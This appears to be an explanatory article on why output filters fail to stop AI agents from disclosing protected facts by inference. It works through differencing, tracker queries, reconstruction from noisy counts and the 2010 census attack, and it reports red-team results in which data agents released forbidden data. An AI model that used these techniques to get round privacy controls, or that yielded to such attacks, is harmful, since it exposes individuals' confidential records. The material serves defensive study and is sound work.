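# Why pattern-matching output filters miss what AI agents reveal by inference

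## What an output filter checks and what a reader can infer

An output filter is a program that checks what an AI system is about to send and blocks or edits any message that contains forbidden material. Companies use them to keep names, account numbers, passwords and medical details away from people who should not have them. The filter only compares text with patterns, but a reader can combine a message with earlier messages and facts from elsewhere to work out something that none of the messages contained. Inferential leakage is the resulting rise in a reader's ability to guess a protected fact. Government statisticians have studied it since at least the 1970s, because they publish tables about people and firms that answered their questions in confidence.

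The problem has grown now that language models work as agents. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in these systems, describes an agent as a language model running in a loop: it chooses an action, takes it, checks the result and repeats until the job is done. A clinical agent reads patient records, a company's analytics agent reads the payroll, and a personal assistant reads its owner's mail. With a chatbot that only answered questions, an operator could enforce privacy at the answer alone. An agent also sends queries to databases, passes arguments to tools, writes notes to a memory that a later session may read, and exchanges messages with other agents. Any of these is a release if somebody can observe it, and the observer is the recipient.

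### How a pattern filter works

The simplest pattern is a word on a list. Presidio, an open-source toolkit for finding personal data in text, has a deny list of terms it should always flag and an allow list of terms it should not, according to Microsoft's documentation. If a project's code name is on the deny list, the filter flags every message containing it.

A regular expression describes a format rather than a particular string. A pattern for three groups of three digits separated by hyphens will match anyone's Canadian social insurance number. Some formats also allow an arithmetic test. The last digit of a UK National Health Service number is a checksum calculated from the first nine, so a program can reject most ten-digit strings that only look like one.

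Names have no fixed format, so filters find them with named-entity recognition, in which a trained model reads the surrounding words and labels stretches of text as a person, a place or an organisation. The model has to tell from context whether "Jordan" is a person or a country. Microsoft's *Presidio* combines all of these techniques. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells companies that run language models a filter built around a trained model that judges text by its context. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* lists 31 built-in types of personally identifiable information (PII), from email addresses to vehicle identification numbers, and customers can add their own regular expressions. When the filter finds a match, it either blocks the whole message or replaces the match with a label such as {NAME}.

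The filter's definitions have to be narrow, because masking every city would make a weather report useless. In the AWS filter, an address can include a street, a city and a postcode, but a city or country on its own does not count, so "the person works in Leeds" goes through.

AWS's recommendation for agents, *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information*, advises developers to run every output path through the same filter: replies to users, messages between agents, writes to memory and audit logs. It recommends masking most personal data and blocking credentials and private keys, and it rates the risk of skipping the practice as high. It also recommends logging each decision and setting an alarm for a rise in detections, which can be a sign of an attack. The filter AWS offers for this does not check the arguments that a model writes into tool calls, so if an agent passes a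 customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, the address arrives unmasked. Developers can add a separate check for this documented gap. Disclosure by inference is harder to fix, because the filter may check every path and still find nothing to match.

### What such filters do well

An agent with access to a customer's record may copy the phone number into a reply even when no attacker is involved. AWS lists relying on the model to censor itself as a common mistake. A regular expression takes very little compute and returns the same result on the same text every time, and an auditor can read the rule to see what it does. Entity recognition is less predictable. AWS describes its filter as probabilistic and advises against giving it single words or short phrases, and Microsoft warns that Presidio may not find all sensitive information.

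Direct leaks also seem to be the most common. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) measured leakage in multi-agent systems across eight orchestration frameworks, the software kits that developers use to connect agents, and concluded that it was primarily direct and spread from agent to agent. After subtracting disclosures that the scenario's policy had authorised, the leakage rate was between 21.0% and 43.4% for four frameworks and below 0.7% for the other four. This is a good argument for having a filter, but the study detected leaks by their meaning, so some of the direct ones may be paraphrases that a string match would miss.

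### Disclosure without a name

Statistical offices use statistical disclosure control to publish results without revealing facts about individuals. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) is an early survey of these methods by US government statisticians. It starts from the observation that almost any table about a population reduces uncertainty about people known to belong to it, even if the table names no one.

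In one worked example, a table counts the recipients of a benefit by county and race. All 30 recipients in County B are Black, so anyone who knows that a neighbour there receives the benefit can infer the neighbour's race. Another table shows that 36 recipients in a state get an average of $190 a month. A reader who knows that $190 is the most the programme pays can infer that all 36 receive exactly that amount. A third table gives total sales of $125 million for an industry with five firms. A reader who knows from another source that one firm employs 80% of the industry's workers can estimate that firm's sales at roughly $100 million.

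The committee found existing definitions too narrow to cover all of these. Ivan Fellegi's, from 1972, required a user to recognise a person in the data and then learn something new about that person. The committee instead adopted the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius's 1977 definition, under which a disclosure has taken place if the release of some statistics makes it possible to determine a characteristic of a person or firm more accurately than without them.

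Dalenius's definition is broad. The reader need not learn the exact value, only get closer to it. The characteristic can be one the survey never asked about. The person need not have taken part in the survey, because the definition covers the whole population and not just those the survey could reach. His framework also treats background knowledge, meaning data from outside the survey, as a separate element.

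Under this definition, nearly every useful table discloses something, and the committee accepted this. A zero-risk rule would end a large share of statistical releases, which the committee called "too great a price". A statistical office therefore has to ask how much a release discloses and whether that much is acceptable. This reasoning later contributed to differential privacy, which guarantees that a result would be almost as likely without any one person's record.

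A successor report, the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994), took over a division into three kinds from a panel of the US National Research Council and the Social Science Research Council:

- Identity disclosure happens when someone identifies a person from the released data, for instance by recognising a nameless record as a neighbour's.
- Attribute disclosure happens when the release reveals something sensitive about a person, as the County B table would if race were confidential.
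- Inferential disclosure happens when the release lets someone determine a characteristic more accurately than before, which is Dalenius's definition again. The $100 million estimate is a case of it.

A name filter guards against the crudest form of identity disclosure, in which the name is printed in the text. Statistical offices remove names as an obvious first step, then turn to the harder problem of preventing people from being identified from the remaining data. They are still working on that problem, and the European *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) came out in a second edition in August 2025.

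### Leakage in bits

Dalenius's "more accurately" needs a number before anyone can compare one release with another. Computer security has a convenient one, which starts from a recipient who gets a single guess at the secret. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) sets out the definitions. Before any release, the recipient does best to name the likeliest candidate, so the chance of being right is the largest probability on the list:

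V(X) = max P(x)

After an output y, the recipient again names the likeliest candidate, now with updated probabilities. Averaging over the outputs that might have appeared gives

V(X|Y) = Σ P(y) · max P(x|y)

Leakage is the recipient's chance of guessing right after seeing the output, divided by their chance before seeing it. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the leakage in bits, so one bit means the chance has doubled.

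Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure of uncertainty, can mislead here. Suppose one suspect has a probability of one half and 1,024 others share the remaining half equally. The entropy is 6 bits, the same as for 64 equally likely suspects, but a reader who guesses the most likely suspect is right half the time rather than one time in 64.

Now for an example small enough to follow by hand. Eight people work in a department and one of them is under investigation. A curious colleague has no idea which, so each has a probability of 1/8. The colleague does have the staff directory:

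| Employee | Works in Leeds | Joined before 2020 | Manages staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | yes | no |
| Chloe | yes | no | yes |
| Dev | yes | no | no |
| Ella | no | yes | yes |
| Farid | no | yes | no |
| Grace | no | no | yes |
| Hugo | no | no | no |

The personnel department's agent can read the case file. Company policy forbids it to name the person in the case but permits general questions about open cases, because managers need the answers for planning. A colleague who starts with eight equally likely candidates asks whether the person works in Leeds. The agent answers "Yes", which leaves Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, so a guess is now right with probability 1/4. The colleague then asks whether the person joined before 2020. The answer "No" leaves Chloe and Dev, and the probability rises to 1/2. Finally, the colleague asks whether the person manages staff,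 and the answer "Yes" leaves only Chloe. None of the three answers contains a name, but together they raise the probability of a right guess from 1/8 to 1. This is a gain of log₂(1 ÷ 1/8) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits, one for each answer.

By Dalenius's definition, the first answer was already a disclosure, because it removed four people from the list. The third answer only made the colleague certain.

Suppose instead that the colleague asks who works in the department and the agent prints all eight names. A name filter masks them all. But the colleague already had the directory, so the chance of a right guess is 1/8 both before and after seeing the names, and the list reveals log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

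A question can leak one bit without splitting the group in half. "Is it Chloe?" gets a yes one time in eight, which reveals 3 bits. A no raises the chance of a right guess only from 1/8 to 1/7, or about 0.19 bits. Averaging the chance of a right guess over both answers, as the definition requires, gives 1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/4, twice the starting value, so the question leaks one bit. In general, an exchange with k possible outcomes can multiply the average chance of a right guess by at most k. Three yes/no answers have eight possible outcomes, so they leak at most 3 bits. Ten have 1,024, which is enough to pick out one person in a company of a thousand.

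The zero for the staff list holds only for a recipient who already had the list. To an outsider who knows only the eight names, the three answers describe a manager in Leeds who joined in 2020 or later. That could be any of the eight, so the answers leak 0 bits. If the agent then hands over the staff list, an ordinary and routinely requested document, the outsider's chance of identifying the person rises from 1/8 to 1, and all 3 bits of that gain come from the list.

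### Why a longer pattern list does not close the gap

A pattern filter's output depends only on the text of the message it is checking. Even an entity recogniser uses only the context inside that message. Whether the message leaks something depends on which fact is protected, everything the agent has released so far and what the recipient already knows, none of which can be determined from its text.

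A filter's verdict on the word "Yes" cannot always match what a reader learns from it. "Yes" leaks 1 bit as the first answer to the curious colleague, but nothing to somebody who already knows that the person works in Leeds. It also leaks nothing as an answer to whether the canteen is open. A filter that checks only the answer must give the same verdict in all three cases, so it either allows the leak or blocks the harmless answers too.

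Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general account of why this happens. They model a system as the set of its possible executions, each of which is the sequence of states in one run. Some security policies apply to each run separately. For example, a program could check the policy "The system may not write to the network after reading from a ..." by reading a log line by line. But noninterference requires that the actions of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe, so whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system can produce. In one of their examples, a system nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A second system always outputs the secret bit. Both systems may output 1 on a given run, and a reader can't tell from that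 output which system produced it.

For the eight employees, measuring the leak requires knowing what the agent would have answered had somebody else been under investigation. If it would have answered "Yes" for all eight, the answer leaks nothing. If it would have answered "Yes" for only four of them, the answer leaks 1 bit. Neither the message nor the full transcript contains this information, since a transcript records a single run. Even a filter with a longer memory would therefore need a model of the other cases. Every information-flow policy that Clarkson and Schneider examined required a comparison between runs, but they do not offer a theorem about all such policies, because "information-flow policy" has no universally accepted formal definition.

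Lahjouji and Colaco survey six kinds of disclosure by agents and find that current output filters target one of them, direct output leakage, in which the agent states the sensitive data in its answer. They call it inference when a single response lets someone deduce an unstated fact, and compositional leakage when the disclosure emerges only from two or more responses together. The answers about Chloe are an example of compositional leakage, since each was within policy on its own.

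An operator who discovers the three-question trick might add office names to the deny list, then joining dates, then job grades. Each addition blocks some useful output, and AWS warns that overly broad masking can degrade an agent's answers so much that users work around the filter. The additions also fail to stop the leak. The agent can write "the northern office" instead of "Leeds", and the colleague never needed it to write "Leeds" anyway. Any two messages that a recipient can tell apart will carry a bit if the agent's choice between them depends on the protected fact. The agent can therefore leak a secret one bit at a time unless the list allows only one message, in which case everybody gets the same reply. Replacing the list with a second language model that judges each message would catch more paraphrases, but that model would have no more basis than the list for blocking the word "Yes"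 unless somebody also gave it the earlier answers and the staff directory.

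## Subtracting two permitted totals: data-analysis agents

A data-analysis agent turns a question in ordinary language into a database query, runs it and reports the result. Companies often want staff to get totals and averages from such an agent without seeing anyone's record. The simplest rule for this is a minimum count, where the database returns a result only if the group has at least, say, ten people.

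Suppose the eleven people in a company's legal team earn £1,012,000 a year between them. A user asks the agent for the team's total pay, then for the total without the team's director. The remaining ten people earn £914,000. Both groups meet the minimum, so the user gets both totals and subtracts:

£1,012,000 − £914,000 = £98,000

Subtracting one total from the other gives 98,000, the director's salary. Statisticians call this differencing. A pattern filter would pass both messages even if it checked for every salary in the company, because neither message contains 98,000.

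The user doesn't have to ask an unusual question. If the team had ten members in March and the director joined in April, anyone who asks for the team's total pay in both months gets the same two figures. A scheduled monthly report would reveal them even if nobody asked. Adam and Wortmann warn in their 1989 survey, *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, that frequent new versions of a database let people exploit the differences in ways that are hard to foresee.

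### Why limits on group size fail

A minimum count needs a matching maximum, because a user barred from asking about one person could otherwise get the total for everybody and subtract the total for everybody except that person. Designers in the 1970s considered databases that answered only for groups of between k and n − k people, where n is the number of records and k is the minimum. In a company of 400 with a minimum of ten, this rule allows groups of 10 to 390, so it still permits both of the legal team's totals.

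*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that users can get round almost any limits of this kind. Its example is a university database of twelve records that rejects any query matching fewer than two of them. Dodd is the only woman who is a computer science professor, so the database rejects queries about "female computer science professors". The user asks for two permitted totals instead. The five women in the database earn $90,000 in total, and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000. Subtracting the second total from the first shows that Dodd earns $15,000.

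The group "women who are not computer science professors" is a tracker, a permitted group that helps the user calculate a forbidden answer. Jan Schlörer devised this method, called the individual tracker, using only counts. The user guesses that Dodd earns $15,000 and asks how many women either are not computer science professors or earn $15,000. The answer is five. It was four without the salary condition, so the extra woman must be Dodd, and she earns $15,000. The same method can confirm a guess about a diagnosis. If the groups are too small for the database to answer, the user can add irrelevant records that cancel out in the subtraction.

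An individual tracker works for one target. Denning and her co-authors added a general tracker, which works for everyone in the database. It can be any group with between 2k and n − 2k members, such as the seven men in the university example. The user adds the men's total ($104,000) to the women's ($90,000) to get $194,000 for everybody. Next come two questions about "men or female computer science professors" and "women or female computer science professors". Together these two groups contain everybody once and Dodd a second time, so

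Dodd's salary = $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000

No question in this attack covers fewer than five people, although the minimum is two.

Raising the minimum, k, does not help much. General trackers can exist until k reaches a quarter of the database, and a variant with two overlapping groups works up to a third. With k at a third, a company of 400 would refuse to give the total pay of any department with fewer than about 133 people. Even when k is near its theoretical maximum of one half, individual trackers usually exist. Denning and colleagues concluded that such severe limits would ruin the database as a source of statistics and still fail to secure its records.

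Trackers are also easy to find. Schlörer found that ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database. Someone who knows ten such facts about a patient can try every way of splitting them in at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries. In 1979 this took a long time at a terminal, but an agent with no cap on its queries could do it from a single instruction.

### Tests on working agents

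Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tried attacks like this on six systems. Four were the open-source agents DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA. The other two were commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent, which the researchers tested in May 2026 with default settings.

Two of the study's fourteen techniques rebuild protected data from permitted queries. In one, the attacker asks each question and combines the answers. In the other, the attacker states a single goal and leaves the agent to plan the queries and do the arithmetic. For each technique, the researchers wrote five attack templates and applied them to five databases, making 25 payloads. They fixed all the payloads before running any. They also ran DB-GPT with four language models.

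| System | Attacker asks step by step | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks | 0% | 4% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| Four open-source agents | 8–44% | 20–40% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |

With 25 payloads, 4% is one successful attack. For Databricks, it was also the only success among 150 payloads that tried to make the system take unauthorised actions or release forbidden data. When the system declined, it often cited the policy it was following. This is a good record, but a system with a true failure rate of 10% would still withstand 25 random attacks about 7% of the time, and these attacks were variations on five designs rather than a random sample.

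Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect as a success, so the percentages are not the share of salaries that an attacker recovered exactly. Both techniques could also exploit database accounts that can read more than the user is allowed to. A low score can be misleading too. DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database, which stops ordinary work as well as attacks.

The results for DB-GPT are easier to interpret, because only the model changed. With Gemini 3 Flash, eight payloads succeeded when the attacker asked the questions and one when the model had to plan them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 show the same pattern, while with DeepSeek-V3.2 both approaches succeeded about equally often. The gap probably arises because the purpose of a request to reconstruct somebody's record is obvious, so a cautious model can decline it, while a request for a department's total looks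 like ordinary work. If so, a more cautious model mainly stops attackers who leave the subtraction to the agent.

### Training a model to spot the subtraction

A model could instead check each new question against the earlier ones. *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to do this. Each model receives the database's structure, a confidentiality rule in plain English and the conversation so far, then decides whether answering the next question would break the rule.

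The ShieldSQL test has 540 dialogues, which cover nine types of attack as well as harmless conversations. One type, called aggregation inference, is differencing. In one example, the rule forbids access to the names and ID numbers of students with learning disabilities. The user asks for the number of these students and the sum of their IDs, then for the average ID of all but the lowest-scoring student. Suppose there are four students, their IDs add up to 70, and the average without the lowest scorer is 19. The other three IDs add up to 57, so the lowest scorer's ID is 70 minus 57, or 13.

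| Method | Differencing attacks caught | Safe dialogues wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check of the question | 3.3% | 12.5% |
| Rule-based check of the results | 3.3% | 12.5% |
| Rule-based check of all database queries so far | 80.0% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3 8B before training | 53.3% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3 8B after training | 80.0% | 15.7% |

The check on the user's question is the closest thing here to a pattern filter. It looks for words similar to the sensitive column names and values in the rule. The scores are consistent with it catching one of 30 differencing dialogues. Scanning the results did no better, since a sum of ID numbers does not look like an ID number.

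Searching every database query so far for sensitive columns caught 80% of harmful dialogues, but it also refused two in five harmless ones. The researchers supplied correct queries for this test. When a language model wrote the queries, as it would in a real product, the catch rate fell to 43.3%.

The trained model matched that 80% with far fewer wrong refusals. Those refusals would still burden an office where attacks are rare, and staff would soon ask for a way around the system. If one dialogue in a hundred is an attack, a system with these error rates wrongly refuses about 19 harmless dialogues for each attack it stops.

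The test used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and Llama 3, which is from the same year. Both are far behind current models, and a newer one might do much better than 50%. GPT-4o caught 92% of attacks in which the user compared a full list of students with a list of those who had no disability, but only half of the attacks that needed arithmetic. When an attacker padded the dialogue with unrelated questions, GPT-4o caught 41.7%, against 63.9% for the trained model. The dialogues had at most three questions, and a working session with an agent can have many more.

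The training data also came from the same process as the test data and covered the same nine types of attack. On SecureSQL, a separate set of dialogues, the trained model's overall accuracy was 64.4% and GPT-4o's was 60.2%. Much of the trained model's advantage on ShieldSQL may therefore come from training on those types of attack.

### Minimum counts and overlap limits for agents

The operator has to enforce a minimum count at the point where individual records become totals. An output filter can't do this, because the text "£914,000" does not show how many people earned the money. Many data agents can write and run Python. If an agent fetches the rows and adds them up in Python, the database receives only a request for rows, with no information about which group the total covers. The operator must either block the agent's access to individual rows or put the check in the tool that runs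 its code.

The rule checks each query separately, so it needs no memory of earlier ones. It is worth having because it blocks direct requests for the director's salary. But it doesn't prevent differencing, which one person can do with two queries in a single session.

An overlap limit deals with the subtraction directly. The legal team's two groups have ten people in common, so a database that refuses any group sharing more than five people with an earlier one would refuse the request for the total without the director. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how much protection this gives. If every query must cover exactly k people, any two queries may share at most r, and the user knows nobody's value beforehand, then finding one person's value takes at least

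1 + (k − 1)/r

queries. For groups of ten that share at most one person, the minimum is ten queries, and the three researchers give a method that needs 19 in a database of 91 or more. Adam and Wortmann judged that for typical settings the number is no practical hindrance. It is even less of one for an agent, which may run dozens of queries in an ordinary task.

The limit also blocks much legitimate work. A hospital could not publish figures for all its patients and also for those on a particular treatment, because the second group is part of the first. A payroll agent could report the company's total or the departments' totals, but not both.

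Google runs a less rigid version in Ads Data Hub, which advertisers use to analyse data about the people who saw their advertisements. According to Google's *Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub*, each row of a result must cover about 50 people, and a budget limits how often a customer can access the same piece of data. Google's *Difference checks* explains that the service also compares the individual users in new results with those in the customer's earlier results, so it can remove a row that overlaps heavily with an old result even if both report the same number of people. If customers choose added noise instead, the minimum falls to about 20 people and the service stops making this comparison.

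The overlap check needs a list of the people whose records went into each earlier answer. Comparing the wording of the questions is not enough, because "the legal team without its director" and "legal staff below grade nine" may pick out the same ten people. So the check must run alongside the database, after the query has selected its records. Each comparison takes time proportional to the size of the database, and the number of comparisons grows with every question.

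### Query auditing and its cost

Query auditing is more precise, because it refuses a query only if the answer would complete a calculation. Chin and Özsoyoğlu's *audit expert*, a 1982 design that Adam and Wortmann describe, treats every total as an equation. For the legal team, with the director's salary as x₁₁, the equations are

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ + x₁₁ = 1,012,000

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ = 914,000

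Before it answers the second query, the program checks whether the equations can be combined to leave a single unknown. Here subtraction leaves x₁₁, so the program refuses. It would also catch trackers on salary totals, since they too consist of additions and subtractions. In some systems a refusal itself reveals data, but this program's decision depends only on which records a query covers, not on the salaries in them.

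The audit expert takes up to about L² steps for each new query on a database of L records. That is 160,000 steps for a company of 400 and 100 trillion for a retailer with ten million customers. It is harder still to choose which queries to answer so that users get as much harmless information as possible. Chin and Özsoyoğlu showed that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

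The program handles only sums, and it stops users from working out exact figures but not from estimating them closely. It would also allow a total for two people, although either of them could subtract their own pay to get the other's. An operator who is aware of what a user already knows can add it as another equation.

When an agent plans the queries, someone must also decide what counts as a release. The agent may run both totals without showing either to the user, then report only the difference. An audit of final answers would miss the calculation. Auditing every query would catch it, but exploratory queries would then reduce the number of answers still allowed, even if the user never saw their results. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking disclosure across the whole chain of reasoning rather than checking only the current query or the final answer. Counting every result that reaches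 the agent is safer, because the user can ask the agent to repeat it.

### New sessions and colluding users

Overlap checks and audits both depend on a log, which is better kept in separate software than in the model's own context, because the model can pay less attention to earlier text as the conversation grows. In another of Wang and colleagues' attacks, a long run of harmless requests reduced the agent's attention to its policy until it allowed queries it should have blocked. This worked in up to 64% of tries on the open-source agents.

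The log also has to track each user across sessions. If it starts afresh with each session, a user can ask for the £1,012,000 total on Monday and the £914,000 total in a new session on Tuesday, and neither session contains anything to refuse. Many companies connect their agent to the database through one shared account, so the database cannot distinguish one user from another. An auditor at the database must either treat the whole company as one user or trust the agent to report each user's identity.

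Even a perfect log for each person fails if two colleagues ask for one total each and compare the answers. Adam and Wortmann thought it infeasible to account for collusion among several users, although they considered it too early to give up on auditing. The operator can keep one log for everybody who might talk to each other, but then the agent might refuse a manager's routine question because of something a stranger asked months earlier. For the eleven salaries, people sharing a log can get at most ten totals that do not follow from one another, since an eleventh would determine every salary.

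Denning and colleagues concluded that no database can keep individual records completely secret and also give exact statistics for any group a user defines. An operator who wants exact figures can restrict the groups. Partitioning divides the records into fixed blocks, and the database answers only for whole blocks or combinations of them. People who pool their answers across any number of sessions can isolate a block but never a person within it. For an agent, the operator would replace free-form queries with a tool that accepts only the names of listed departments, each with at least ten people.

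Partitioning needs no log of questions, but it does not by itself protect the director who joins in April. The operator also has to hold back changes until several people have joined or left a block, so the agent's figures will sometimes be out of date. The agent cannot answer questions that cut across the blocks, such as what the company pays its women.

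## Reconstructing records from many published statistics

An operator who wants an agent to answer questions about any group can add errors to the answers instead of restricting the groups. If each pay total may be wrong by £50,000, a user who subtracts one from another gets only a poor estimate of the director's salary. But the user can ask for more totals, and many rough answers together may fit only one set of records. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors must be to prevent this.

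### Rebuilding four records from rough counts

Suppose a company's agent may not reveal who belongs to a trade union, but it may count the members in any group of two or more. To blur the counts, the software adds one to some of them at random. A user who knows this rule asks about pairs among the four employees in Leeds:

| Pair | Count reported | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 2 | At least one is a member |
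| Ana and Chloe | 2 | At least one is a member |
| Ana and Dev | 1 | They are not both members |
| Ben and Chloe | 1 | They are not both members |
| Chloe and Dev | 2 | At least one is a member |

A reported 2 could mean one member or two, and a reported 1 could mean none or one, so no single count shows whether any particular person is a member. But if Ana weren't a member, Ben and Chloe would both have to be, and the count for that pair rules this out. So Ana is a member, and it follows that Dev isn't, Chloe is and Ben isn't.

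The user recovered all four facts even though two of the five counts were wrong (Ana and Ben, Chloe and Dev). There were 16 possible lists, so the chance of guessing the right one rose from 1/16 to 1, a leak of 4 bits. With other random errors, several lists might have fitted the counts, and the user would have needed to ask more questions.

Dinur and Nissim's result covers a database in which each person has a secret 0 or 1. The attacker asks how many 1s there are in various groups, and every answer is within E of the truth. Suppose the attacker has an answer for every possible group and picks any list of 0s and 1s that fits them all to within E. For the group of people whose true value is 0, the true count is 0, so the answer is at most E, and the attacker's list can have a 1 for at most 2E of them. By the same reasoning, the list is wrong about at most 2E of the people whose true value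 is 1, so it is wrong about at most 4E people in total. In a database of 10,000 people with errors of up to 100, the attacker gets at least 9,600 records right.

Nobody could carry out this attack on a real company, since even 400 people form 2⁴⁰⁰ groups. Dinur and Nissim's faster attack needs only about n(log₂ n)² randomly chosen groups, if the errors are small compared with √n. For a company of 400, this is roughly 30,000 questions with errors well below 20. The attacker treats each secret as an unknown number between 0 and 1, uses linear programming (a standard way to solve large systems of constraints) to find values that fit the answers, and rounds each to 0 or 1. This works because two lists that disagree about a large share of the people usually give counts for a random group that differ by about √n, and errors much smaller than that can't hide the difference.

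Dwork and Nissim conclude in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that the noise needed to protect people makes a database almost useless unless users ask far fewer questions than there are records. They also note that this limit on questions becomes realistic as databases grow. An analyst who asks a retailer's agent a thousand questions about ten million customers is well within the limit, but an agent working on the records of 400 staff could exceed it in an afternoon.

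### The 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about the 309 million people it counted in 2010, or nearly 500 per person. Its rules were looser for tables than for individual records. It released records only as a 10% sample, with no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. Its tables covered areas as small as a census block, which can have a single resident.

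Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether the tables were safer. The team, most of them current or former Bureau staff, used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The easiest case was a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table lists the resident as White, another as a man aged 25 to 29, and a third as not Hispanic. Combining the three gives a record that appears in no single table.

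For larger blocks, the researchers turned each published count into an equation and used a commercial solver to find whole-number solutions. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, has 16 residents, four White and 12 Black, and only one set of 16 records fits its tables. Anyone who knows that their neighbour is the man aged 67 to 69 on that block can work out the race in his census record.

The researchers also calculated how far any two solutions could differ. When they grouped ages into 38 bands, only one solution existed for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Across the country, at most 20.1% of the rebuilt records could differ from the file behind the tables. An attacker can do the same calculation from public data to find out which blocks have only one solution.

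This largely answers the objection in Muralidhar's *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022) that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would attach different identities to the records. The objection still partly holds for the other 211 million people, although their reconstructions can differ only in race, ethnicity and exact age within a band.

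The Bureau made the tables from a file that differed slightly from the original responses, because it had swapped some households between locations to protect them. Even so, 91.9% of the rebuilt records matched a real response when age was in bands, and 46.6% matched when age was exact.

### Did the census attack beat guessing?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, had already criticized the lower figure, which the Bureau then gave as 46.48%, because the Bureau had no control group. In their simulation, a random combination of age and sex matched somebody on a block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is correct in 77.8% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's result.

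Abowd and his co-authors reply that this simulation let many invented people match the same real person, while theirs used each person only once. But their own national results support part of the criticism. To put names to the rebuilt records, they linked them by block, sex and age to two lists. One was commercial data from around 2010, and the other was an ideal list with the names, sexes and ages that people had given in the census. They then checked the race and ethnicity that each link supplied:

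| Attacker's list | People linked | Race and ethnicity correct | Accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the block's commonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data | 166.1 million | 68.5 million | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| Census-quality data | 267.8 million | 208.5 million | 77.9% | 76.6% |

Most Americans live among people of their own race, so a reader can infer a person's race from their neighbourhood. On the commercial data, an attacker would have done better by guessing this way than by using the reconstruction. The headline numbers of re-identified people are therefore weak evidence of harm.

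The Bureau's best evidence comes from people for whom this guess is wrong. In the blocks with only one solution, 3.36 million people differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity and were also the only resident of their sex and age band. With the census-quality list, the attack linked 2.42 million of them and was right about 2.30 million, or 95.2%. Guessing the most common answer was right for 2.5% of them, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's population was right for 20.2%. With the commercial list, the attack reached far fewer people, about 587,000, but was about as accurate.

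In a block where everyone else is White, only the Asian resident's own response puts an Asian person in the tables, so the attack must be getting the resident's race from that response. Ruggles and Van Riper doubt that any outsider would go to this much trouble to learn facts that are often available elsewhere. Their doubt is plausible for race, but Abowd and colleagues answer that other census tables could reveal more sensitive facts, such as whether a child is adopted or a couple is in a same-sex marriage.

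The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. When the researchers applied the 2020 method to the 2010 data, accuracy for the same vulnerable group fell to 21.8%, about as good as random guessing. With half of all homes swapped instead, accuracy was still 77.9%. Differential privacy adds some error to nearly every figure below state level, which Ruggles and Van Riper argue will damage social and health research.

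### Inference from fewer statistics than people

A data agent will rarely publish 500 figures per person. In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) studied the case where there are fewer statistics than people, by default one for every four people, or about 114 counts for a group of 454. The attacker wants to learn whether one person is Hispanic. The attacker already knows that person's other details, a combination nobody else in the group shares, and has records of similar people. The researchers assigned the Hispanic label by coin flip, so the other details gave no hint of it.

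DeSIA first checks whether the counts prove what the target's label is. A solver finds a set of records that fits the counts and notes the target's label in it. It then looks for another set in which the target has a different label. If there is none, the first label must be right. Otherwise, DeSIA estimates which label is most likely. It builds 20,000 imitation databases that include the target, calculates the same statistics for each, and trains a simple model to predict the target's label from those statistics. For example, a slightly high count of Hispanic men over 18 makes it slightly more likely that a particular man is one of them.

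The attack ranked a random Hispanic target above a random non-Hispanic one 75% of the time, compared with 64% for the best earlier method and 50% for random guessing. It also identified the most exposed people, 14% of the Hispanic targets, while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand of the others. Even without the targets whose label the counts fully determined, it identified 6% at the same error rate.

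These attackers know a great deal, perhaps more than most real ones. But a colleague with a staff directory knows nearly as much, and an agent that answers a hundred or so questions about a company of 450 releases about as many counts. Query auditing that looks for exact solutions would catch only the first half of DeSIA.

### Differential privacy and the Laplace mechanism

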